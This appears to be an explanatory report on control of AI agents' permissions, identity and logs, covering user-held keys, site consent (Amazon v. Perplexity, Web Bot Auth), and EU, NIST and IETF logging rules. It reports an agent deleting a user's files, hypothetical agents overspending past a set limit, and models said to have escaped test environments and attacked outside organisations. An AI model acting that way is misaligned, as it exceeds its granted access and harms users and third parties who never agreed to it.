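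Dana's limits on resources can also get lost along the chain. NostrAgent treats an empty list of resources as "no restriction", so if one agent leaves the list blank, her earlier limits no longer bind the agents after it. The permissions are simple labels, so they cannot express a condition such as "only on a day when I have no meetings". If a thief publishes conflicting messages to separate groups of relays, sites that consult different groups cannot detect the conflict.

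Privacy is another weakness. To help people choose between unfamiliar agents, NostrAgent lets agents publish signed endorsements of each other. Anyone can read these and work out which agents deal with which. A central identity provider could track Dana's agents across services, but NostrAgent makes part of that information public. Larsen and Moghaddam tested the prototype with only five agents and three relays, so its behaviour at a realistic scale is unknown.

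NostrAgent shows what Dana permits, but a booking site's operator may also want to know what kind of agent is using the site. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with decentralised identifiers, which people can create without a central provider. Whoever sets up the agent registers its identifier on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company runs, and creates two pairs of keys. The administrative key can change the agent's identity record. The agent uses a separate key for everyday signing, so an attacker who steals that key can't change the record.

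Issuers then test the agent and sign credentials about its model, tools and compliance with regulations. Before dealing with the agent, another agent sends it a random number, which it must sign together with its credentials so that a thief can't reuse an old reply. The other agent can also check that it currently works by setting a short task, such as summarising a text and looking up the date with a tool.

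These credentials describe the agent but not what Dana allows it to do, so she would still need to grant permission some other way. The design also requires people to trust the issuers. Each verifier keeps a list of issuers it accepts, and the security proof assumes that those issuers do their job correctly. If most websites accepted the same few issuers, those issuers would gain much of the power that the design takes from identity providers.

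A user can also set detailed limits without holding the keys. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website where users choose which data each of their agents may see. A key server issues temporary keys, which in the example settings last two hours for a highly trusted agent and five minutes for one with low trust. Dana could adjust her agents' access precisely, but the website has to contact the key server whenever an agent logs in, so the server's operator could lock them all out.

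### Careless approval, lost keys and the employer's claim

Control over permissions means little if the user taps "allow" without reading. An agent that asks before every email and purchase may ask dozens of times a day, and many people will stop paying attention, a problem known as consent fatigue. Kapoor and colleagues cite cookie banners as an example of rules so ineffective that people have become complacent about online tracking. Some providers also combine several services in one approval, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* reminds users to review each one.

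Constant prompts can cause consent fatigue in anyone who answers them, including an administrator who approves requests from hundreds of agents. Dana could instead set a few lasting rules, such as a €400 limit and a list of approved shops, and decide only on purchases that fall outside them. Muse's Sentinel could similarly reduce prompts, but users would then depend on Meta's judgement about which actions deserve their attention.

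Lasting rules only help people who understand what they are permitting. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that even people who work at AI companies can be surprised by what an agent does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, warned that agents could leak medical information or empty bank accounts with little input from users.

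Kapoor and colleagues accept that few people will build their own agents, and they expect small companies to do it for them. User control would then mostly mean choosing a company to trust, much as people choose a lawyer. They also concede that these companies would face the same temptations as platforms and that nobody has worked out how to keep an agent loyal to its user. A signed permission can limit the damage from a disloyal or confused agent, but it can't ensure that the agent makes good decisions.

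Earlier attempts to give people control of their data have often failed, partly because a new service is of little use until many others join. Kapoor and colleagues think agents are more likely to succeed because they can work through websites people already use. But this depends on the websites letting agents in. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy, for example, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

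If Dana forgets her password, Google can restore her account, but nobody can restore a private key that only she held. NostrAgent reduces this risk with a spare key. When Dana creates her identity, she publishes the spare's fingerprint, and only the spare can then replace the current key. A thief who steals the current key can't take over the identity permanently, and Dana can recover it if she stored the spare somewhere else. She then has to reissue the permissions she signed with the old key. By default, the old key keeps working for an hour while the change reaches the relays. If she loses both keys, she can't recover the identity.

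She could leave a copy of her key with a company, but then that company could sign permissions in her name. Splitting the key among several people or companies would prevent any one of them from using it alone, but would take her more effort. The user-held key that Meta has promised for Muse has the same problem, because Meta couldn't decrypt the data of someone who had lost their key. For most people, an account that a provider can restore is probably safer than a key that nobody can replace, which is a good reason to let a provider issue their grants.

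Employers also have a claim to control. If Dana's flight is for a business trip, the assistant reads a work calendar and acts for the company. The company may have to answer for what the assistant does, and it needs to be able to cut off access on the day she leaves her job. If revoking access required her signature, she could keep an agent running inside the company's systems after she left. In OpenAI's business products, according to its *App Security Whitepaper*, administrators control centrally which apps employees can use, and an employee's own permission settings cannot override the company's policy.

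This claim covers the employer's accounts but not Dana's private ones. The employer can hold the grant for the work calendar while Dana holds the grant for her payment card, and a task that uses both would need permission from both. Signed permissions suit this arrangement because the first signature in a chain can come from either a company's key or a person's.

### Keeping a copy of the log

Someone who doesn't control an assistant's access may still need its log. Suppose the assistant buys a €900 ticket and Dana's employer accuses her of ordering it. The employer was entitled to grant and revoke the assistant's access. But if the employer also has the only copy of the log, Dana may be unable to show that she set a €400 limit.

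In the business version of ChatGPT, the employer gets the logs. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says eligible customers can export logs of when agents ran, what triggered them and which connections they used. OpenAI describes the logs as immutable, and 99% of events appear in them within 30 minutes. Dana would have to ask her employer for a copy. With Muse, she could read the audit trail herself in an app that Meta controls, but she would need her own copy if she lost access to her account or wanted to show her bank what Muse had done.

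A user could keep every permission she signed and prove what she allowed her AI assistant to do, but these permissions wouldn't show what the assistant then asked a booking site to do. For that she would need records from the site, perhaps as receipts encrypted so that only she can read them.

Dana's employer would lose little control by giving her a copy of the log. The main difficulty is other people's privacy, because a full log might contain colleagues' messages or customers' names. The employer could limit her copy to the tasks she started and include only the times, amounts, permissions and decisions. It should send her each entry as soon as the system writes it, since a copy made after a dispute has begun could already contain changes.

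## The case for control by the websites and networks agents visit

Dana can allow her assistant to use her account at a booking site, but the site's owner pays for the computers that answer the assistant's requests and may have to refund a ticket that the assistant bought by mistake. Many website owners therefore argue that Dana's permission covers her account, and that they should decide separately whether to admit the assistant to the site.

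### What agents cost the sites they visit

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to the websites Cloudflare protects is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. An assistant comparing fares can open hundreds of pages in the time a person would take to read three, and the site pays for the computing whether or not anyone buys a ticket. A site funded by advertising also earns less, because advertisers don't want to pay to show ads to a program.

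Fraud is harder to handle when many people share one agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that the site sees an intermediary and not the user behind it. Suppose 10,000 people use the same assistant and one of them tries out stolen cards at a booking site. The site can block the assistant, which shuts out 9,999 honest customers, or it can put up with the fraud. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents create and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites.

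One remedy Rijo describes is a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code computed from other data, so the site could recognise a returning troublemaker without learning the person's name. Users would still lose some privacy. If the code were the same at every site, sites could combine their records and track Dana across the web.

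Amazon made the broader argument for site consent in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said applications that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal with restaurants and airlines. Amazon also complained that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage.

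The delivery comparison is apt because a restaurant can suffer when an app takes orders for it without asking. Amazon has done something similar. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. An experimental Amazon tool copied her product listings and placed orders at her shop for Amazon's customers. She was glad of the sales at first, but then people began to complain. Her case supports the principle that Amazon defends, but it also weakens Amazon's credibility in defending it.

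Sites also have less respectable reasons to refuse agents. Perplexity, an AI company Amazon has sued over a shopping agent, says Amazon wants to protect its advertising and its attempts to sell shoppers more, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon disputes this and says agents give its customers a worse shopping experience. It told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products without taking their history into account. But Dana may send an agent because she doesn't want a shop to choose what she sees.

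The case for requiring a site's consent is strong when an agent overloads the site, hides its identity or makes fraud harder to stop, but much weaker when a large shop turns away an agent for finding a lower price elsewhere. A rule that lets sites refuse any agent for any reason protects both kinds of refusal, and outsiders will often struggle to tell them apart.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test so far concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter in late 2025 telling it to stop, and then sued.

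How Comet works turned out to matter a great deal. It runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer requests the pages from Amazon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others told the appeals court that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and that the court found this consistent with how both companies described their systems.

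Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information from it. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company entered Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. She considered Perplexity's conduct much the same and cited "strong evidence" that it lacked Amazon's authorization. At this stage of the case, she gave the site's refusal more weight than the user's consent. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's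 systems and destroy the data they had collected. The order hardly took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports.

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. It reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant. Perplexity did not access them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason, because that law also applies to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

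The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law, which is a criminal law as well as a civil one, could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). American courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused, and the panel did so here.

The court concluded that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to decide whose authorization Perplexity would have required, the user's or the site's. It said that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. A footnote adds that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service.

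Those terms are now Amazon's best route, but they bind the wrong party for its purposes. Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to the people who use or allow an agent, not to companies like Perplexity, according to *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amazon might therefore have a clearer claim against Dana than against the company that built her assistant. Few shops would want to sue their customers, although closing a customer's account is much easier.

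Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy wrote, sees no comfortable answer. If terms of service can forbid any agent, people could accidentally break a contract during ordinary browsing. But Amazon had clearly said that it did not want these agents, and server owners need some power to refuse access to fend off attacks. Goldman also expects owners to claim more of that power than they need.

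On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. It now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. As of early December 2026, that filing was the latest reported step. No injunction bars the Assistant from Amazon, and whether Amazon can exclude it by contract remains undecided.

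The ruling may not help agents with a different design. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines, not the customer's laptop, contact the shop. A court could still find that the customer "accesses" the shop, since Muse acts on the customer's instructions, but it could not rely on the customer's laptop making the contact, which made Comet's case fairly simple. If the court decided otherwise, the same errand could be lawful with one assistant and unlawful with another because of where the software runs.

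Without waiting for a court to settle the question, Amazon began showing people who sent Muse to shop there a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the store's conditions. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The August ruling doesn't require a site to serve an agent, so in practice a site that can recognise an agent can usually keep it out.

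### How a site recognises an agent

Recognition has traditionally been unreliable. A program can describe itself in a line of text that accompanies each request, but anybody can copy that text. Sites also check the network address a request comes from, although many programs may share an address, and addresses change. Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the basic arrangement, which for Dana's booking would work like this:

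1. The agent vendor creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key at a fixed location on a web domain that it controls.
3. When the assistant requests a page from the booking site, the vendor's software signs the request with the private key. It adds the domain where the public key can be found and the time at which the signature expires.
4. The site, or a network such as Cloudflare that handles traffic for it, fetches the public key from that domain or uses a stored copy.
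5. It checks that the signature matches the key, that the vendor made it for this site and that it has not expired.
6. The site applies its own policy. It might admit the assistant, limit how many pages it can open, charge it or turn it away.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the private key for that domain. Impostors therefore can't impersonate a well-known vendor without its key, and a vendor can't easily blame them for trouble its own agent caused. A site can also record an agent's actions independently of the vendor, and including the signatures in that log provides reliable evidence of where the requests came from.

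Nothing in this exchange shows that Dana exists, that she asked for a flight or that she set a limit of €400. If the assistant ignored her limit and bought a €900 ticket, the request would still carry a valid signature. To check that she authorized the purchase, the site would also need a delegation token or a signed permission from her. The signature is also only required to cover the name of the site, not the contents of an order, so a signed request is not necessarily a signed purchase.

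A signature also doesn't show how an agent behaves. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) concedes that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour, and the company is introducing a system that keeps checking whether the bots it has verified respect each site's wishes. For example, it checks whether they obey robots.txt, a file in which a site states what automated visitors may read, and whether they slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests.

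This scheme works poorly for agents that run on the user's own computer. If a vendor put its private key into a browser that millions of people install, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign any request they liked. The vendor could instead sign each request on its own servers, but then it would learn more about what its users do online. Comet's local design, which helped Perplexity in court, is therefore also the hardest kind to identify by signature.

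The larger difficulty is that signing is voluntary. An agent that doesn't sign can try to pass for a person using an ordinary browser, and a vendor has little reason to identify its agents if sites use the information to exclude them. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but doing so would make Muse easier to block. Signing is likely to spread only if enough sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

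The Internet Engineering Task Force created a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025, where engineers from competing companies can argue over the design. But a draft can spend years in such a group, and it becomes a standard only after the task force approves it. In November 2026 a new coalition said it would take the wider problem of agent identity to the task force. Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed, which makes it hard to judge whose interests it represents.

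### Cloudflare's list and its critics

A site that can verify signatures still has to decide which signers to trust. A small shop has no time to investigate hundreds of agent vendors, so it will probably rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare introduced one in August 2025, a category called "signed agents". Vendors whose agents sign their requests apply to Cloudflare, which reviews each application and decides whether to add the agents. Cloudflare's customers can then set a rule for the whole category.

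The best-known objection came within days, in an essay titled *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers*. Anyone can write a browser or put up a website without applying to a company first. The essay argues that if agents have to be on Cloudflare's list to reach a large number of sites, they will in effect need a private company's permission to use the web. A student who builds an agent at home would have to fill in the same form as OpenAI and wait for an answer from a company with no obligation to the student.

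Cloudflare answers that the protocol is open. Any vendor can publish a key, and any site can verify a signature, without involving Cloudflare. In October 2025 it also proposed a common format for registries, which list agents and the addresses of their keys. Anyone could publish a registry, so a university might list research agents and a trade association shopping agents. A site could combine several registries or write its own.

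Both sides have money at stake. Some of the critics sell scraping services, which collect data from websites automatically, and they would lose business if sites became better at refusing them. Cloudflare sells site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access, so it gains when site owners worry about agents. It also sells tools for building agents, so it reviews the products of its customers' competitors. These financial interests don't make either side's argument wrong.

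Cloudflare is right about the format, but it is not yet clear how sites will use it. An open format does little to spread power if most sites consult the same list. Email's protocols, for example, are open and anyone can run a mail server, but a new server's messages may go straight to spam if a few large providers distrust it. Those providers have this power because they host so many people's mailboxes.

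Estimates usually put Cloudflare in front of about a fifth of all websites. That is far from a monopoly, but agents often need several sites for one task. Suppose Cloudflare blocks any agent that isn't on the list from every site it serves, and Dana's assistant, which isn't listed, has to compare fares at five sites chosen at random. The chance that none of the five uses Cloudflare is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the assistant would be blocked from at least one site on about two trips in three.

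This calculation assumes the worst, and the real figure could be much lower, because a site can use Cloudflare for speed or protection and still admit unlisted agents. Settling the matter would require knowing the share of sites that admit agents only if they are on Cloudflare's list, which the estimates of Cloudflare's size don't measure. That share could also change quickly if Cloudflare altered a default setting, since many owners of small sites never change the defaults.

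Since July 2026 all Cloudflare customers have been able to set separate rules for agents, bots that gather material for search and bots that collect training data, according to the company's *Your site, your rules* (2026). In November Cloudflare added controls specifically for personal agents, which it announced in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). A newspaper could now refuse bots that collect training data but let in an assistant that a subscriber has sent to fetch an article. The site's owner makes that choice, though Cloudflare still decides which category a visitor belongs to.

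A network can also judge an agent's conduct better than a single site can. An agent that sends 50 requests to each of 10,000 shops may look harmless to each shop, while a network that serves them all can see half a million requests. But a network's mistakes also do more harm. Dana can book elsewhere if the booking site wrongly blocks her assistant, but if Cloudflare wrongly removes the assistant from its list, every site that follows the list may turn it away on the same day. The vendor then has to persuade Cloudflare before it can regain access to any of those sites.

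Who controls access therefore depends largely on whether a site owner can easily overrule the network. Suppose the booking site wants Dana's assistant as a customer, but Cloudflare has not listed it. If the owner can add the vendor's key to the site's own rules in a few minutes, Cloudflare's list is only advice. If that option is missing, costs extra or is hard to find, Cloudflare has made the decision for the owner.

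## The case for public rules on who must grant and log

An employer uses an AI agent to sort 2,000 job applications. The agent misreads a gap in the employment history of one applicant, Karim, and rejects him. Karim didn't choose the agent, grant it access or accept its terms, and he doesn't run a website it visited. A system that divides control among operators, users and websites therefore gives him no control. The employer and the agent vendor decided what the agent logs and how long to keep the logs. If they kept almost no records, Karim can't find out what went wrong, and a court has little to examine.

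A company that keeps a log pays to store it and may have to hand over evidence against itself. Much of the benefit goes to people like Karim, to courts and to regulators. Even an honest company therefore has reason to record less than the public needs. Users can also have reason to avoid logs, since someone who uses an agent to harass a former partner would prefer a product that keeps none. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that even official guidance, in this case from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can neglect the injured party.

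EU payment law already has public rules on granting and logging that would apply to the payment for Dana's flight. Her bank usually has to confirm an online payment with two separate checks, such as her phone and her fingerprint, even if she and the agent vendor would prefer otherwise. If she later denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. The bank's record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough to show that she agreed.

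New EU rules on defective products, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026, extend similar help to people who never dealt with the company. Someone with a plausible claim for an injury, damaged property or destroyed private data can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so the rule works much better alongside a duty to keep logs.

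### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains such a duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit decisions, education, law enforcement and border control, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The agent that rejected Karim would probably fall under the Act's logging rules, while Dana's travel assistant would not. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider", which for an agent is normally its vendor.

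| Provision | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs under its control when they make a reasoned request |

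The AI Act's six-month retention period for logs is a minimum. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Under the new product liability rules, a claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes its logs after seven months might therefore comply with the AI Act but have no logs to disclose when an injured person sues.

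The European Commission's *Article 12* specifies the purposes of logging more than the contents of the logs. It requires logging to make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its intended use. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The provider has to work out which events serve those purposes. For a recruitment agent, they might include each document it opened and each candidate it rejected, but the article doesn't list them.

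The only detailed list of what logs must contain applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It covers the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, gives much the same list without mentioning that it applies only to those systems. A company that followed the notes for an AI recruitment agent would record matches against a database that may not exist and could miss the reasons for a rejection.

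*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, identifies a related weakness in typical logs. They contain inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but the paper argues that many serious failures arise from how people and AI systems work together, for instance when nobody knows who was supposed to check a decision. Karim's employer might have a complete list of the agent's tool calls but no record of whether the recruiter read the rejection before approving it.

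Companies don't yet have to comply. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* recounts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, including employment, education and access to essential services;
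- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Karim's employer could therefore use an agent bought in 2027 for years without the Act's logging duties applying.

*Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards companies need and the Commission's guidelines were not finished. Two of the planned standards, both still drafts in 2025, deal with logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standard matters more for the Act because once the Commission formally recognises a European standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal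 requirements. An international standard doesn't have that effect unless the European bodies adopt it.

### Records without an independent writer

These articles don't require anyone outside the provider and the deployer to write or hold a copy of the log. The provider designs the logging, the two companies store the results, and an authority can ask for them later. For most stand-alone uses, including recruitment, the provider also assesses its own compliance before it sells the system. The Act does require protection against outsiders who try to tamper with a system, but when a company could lose a lawsuit because of its own log, the main worry is that the company itself will tamper with it.

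EU law is stricter about lorries. A haulage company must fit each vehicle with a tachograph, which records driving time, and have an approved workshop install, seal and regularly inspect it. Roadside inspectors can read the data directly. Drivers and companies still handle the device, and some have found ways to cheat, but they cannot simply write their own account of the journey. By contrast, an AI agent's provider or deployer can change its harness at any time because it is ordinary software.

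The logs are still useful even though the law doesn't address this point. Falsifying evidence is a serious offence in most countries, and an employee may report it. If a deployer has a duty to keep logs, a court also has grounds for suspicion when they are missing. But a regulator that receives a log that appears complete has no general way to tell whether the harness recorded everything, and logging alone cannot establish whether the deployer obeyed the rules.

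The Act regulates granting even less closely. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee those systems, and these people must be able to stop them. The Act doesn't specify who should issue an agent's permissions or whether the same company may also write the log. A single operator could therefore hold all four powers and still comply with the Act.

### What the Commission can demand

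Separate rules apply to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office. It can do the following:

- demand documents and information, and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary;
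- require a company to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendment also expanded the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The first test of these powers concerns agents that got out of control. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. None of the four victims had agreed to take part.

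OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

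The Commission may lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory. A test that was meant to stay in a closed environment but reached real companies fits neither category well. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

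The episode supports public powers because a regulator can press for answers that a company has chosen not to volunteer. An injured company would normally have to sue to obtain the documents. But the Commission can only collect records that exist. If a test environment never logged how an agent got out, a fine might encourage better logs, but it wouldn't explain what happened. The victims' records of the attacks on their systems could fill part of the gap.

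### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST has taken a voluntary approach. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published in February (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the people they act for, logging what they do, and tracking the data and prompts that influence them.

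The paper put its hardest questions to the public, including how to make agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Another was how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorization so firmly that nobody can later deny them. NIST explains elsewhere that this property, called non-repudiation, matters especially for payments and health records. It would help Dana's bank show that she approved a ticket, and help Dana show that she set a €400 limit.

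*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The agency has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. It expects to write a draft project description next, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The final product would be a practice guide based on systems that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercial technology.

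A practice guide can still matter a great deal, because government departments may write it into contracts and a court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But its first version would leave out much of the problem. Booth and colleagues started with agents inside companies, where an employer can see and control most of the system, and left agents from untrusted outside sources and agents for individuals to possible later stages. The initial project does not cover Dana's personal assistant or an agent that attacks a stranger's servers.

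### The Internet Engineering Task Force draft

The most specific logging rules so far come from the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which the task force's working group on workload identity continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System). The draft treats an agent as a "workload", a running program that needs its own identity, and combines existing standards instead of inventing new ones.

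The draft's minimum audit fields include the agent, the person it acted for, the action requested and the decision. These would help an investigator trace Karim's rejection to a particular agent and permission. But the fields focus on authorization, so a log could contain all of them for Dana's booking without recording whether the site sold her a ticket or at what price. The draft recommends but does not require that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including its results.

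The draft requires records to be tamper-evident but doesn't specify how. Munoz, in a separate proposal to the task force, points out that the draft defines no signed record of the authorization decision and leaves the format to each implementer. One company might sign every entry with a key held by an outsider, while another might keep the key on the same server as the log, where anyone who controls the server could rewrite an entry and sign it again. Both companies might call their records tamper-evident, so an auditor would need to know who holds the key.

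The draft's rule that an "allow" button in the agent's own window isn't enough also helps settle disputes. Suppose Dana taps "allow" in the assistant's window, the assistant buys a €900 ticket, and she says the window showed €400. If that tap were enough, the only record of it might belong to the agent vendor, whose product is under suspicion. Because the authorization server must also issue a grant, it has its own record of the approval. That record is independent of the agent vendor only if the vendor doesn't also run the authorization server.

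Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for asking a user on another device suits approvals the agent requests at the start of a task, but fits poorly when the need arises partway through. Agents often discover while working that a purchase has become more expensive or that they need another account, so engineers may have to design something new for the cases where approval matters most.

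*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) goes further and proposes linking, in one audit, what the user intended, what she delegated, what a server authorized and what the agent did. An investigator could then see at which point €400 became €900. The proposal is an early draft from engineers at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT.

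None of these documents is binding. In the task force's drafts, "MUST" means a system has to meet the requirement in order to conform to the specification, but nobody has to adopt the specification. A legislature could make a finished standard binding on certain deployers.

### Companies that write their own rules

The most obvious objection to relying on such standards is that the companies they would bind also write them. The adopted draft's six authors all work for companies that sell agents, cloud services or security products. Anthropic's Paul Carleton wrote *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), which adapts the draft for platforms that host many agents. NIST has also heard from interested parties such as the identity company SpruceID, which recommended its experience with credentials and digital wallets in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026).

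Their expertise is a good reason to involve them. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, the draft began because engineers kept seeing proposals that reinvented token formats and other things that already worked. Regulators would probably have made some of the same mistakes. The task force also works publicly, so a university or consumer group can read the drafts and object, although few have staff who can follow years of technical discussion.

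Influence on a standard is easier to find in what the standard leaves out. The adopted draft lets each deployment set its own retention period and excludes compliance criteria from its scope. Those decisions would cost companies money and expose them to lawsuits. Engineers have an innocent reason for leaving them out, since the right period varies by industry and a technical body has no authority to set it. But if legislators adopt the standard as written, they leave the choice to the companies.

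Engineers could sensibly define the format of a log entry, while legislators decide who must keep it and for how long, who may read it, and whether a second party must hold a copy. Competition law could deal separately with large companies that use a standard to exclude rivals.

### Government registries

A government could also register agents directly, much as it registers cars, so that an injured person could look up an agent's identifier and find out whom to sue. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital identities for AI agents and said the government lacked a unified system for establishing them across its agencies. That would help agencies recognise agents on government systems, which is a much smaller task than registering every agent in the country.

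Existing public registers mostly list products or services. The AI Act provides for an EU database in which companies register many high-risk systems before selling them. China has required companies to file details of certain recommendation algorithms since 2022. The public can learn from either kind of register that a recruitment system exists and who supplies it, but not which copy of the agent rejected Karim or who gave it access to his application.

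A register of individual agents would be enormous, because a deployer may start thousands of them in a day and stop most of them within minutes. It would also give the government great power. If websites admitted only registered agents, officials could disable an opposition newspaper's research agents by cancelling their registration. A private gatekeeper could do similar harm, but a government can also punish people who try to evade its controls. Courts and independent agencies can restrain this power in some countries but would offer little protection in others.

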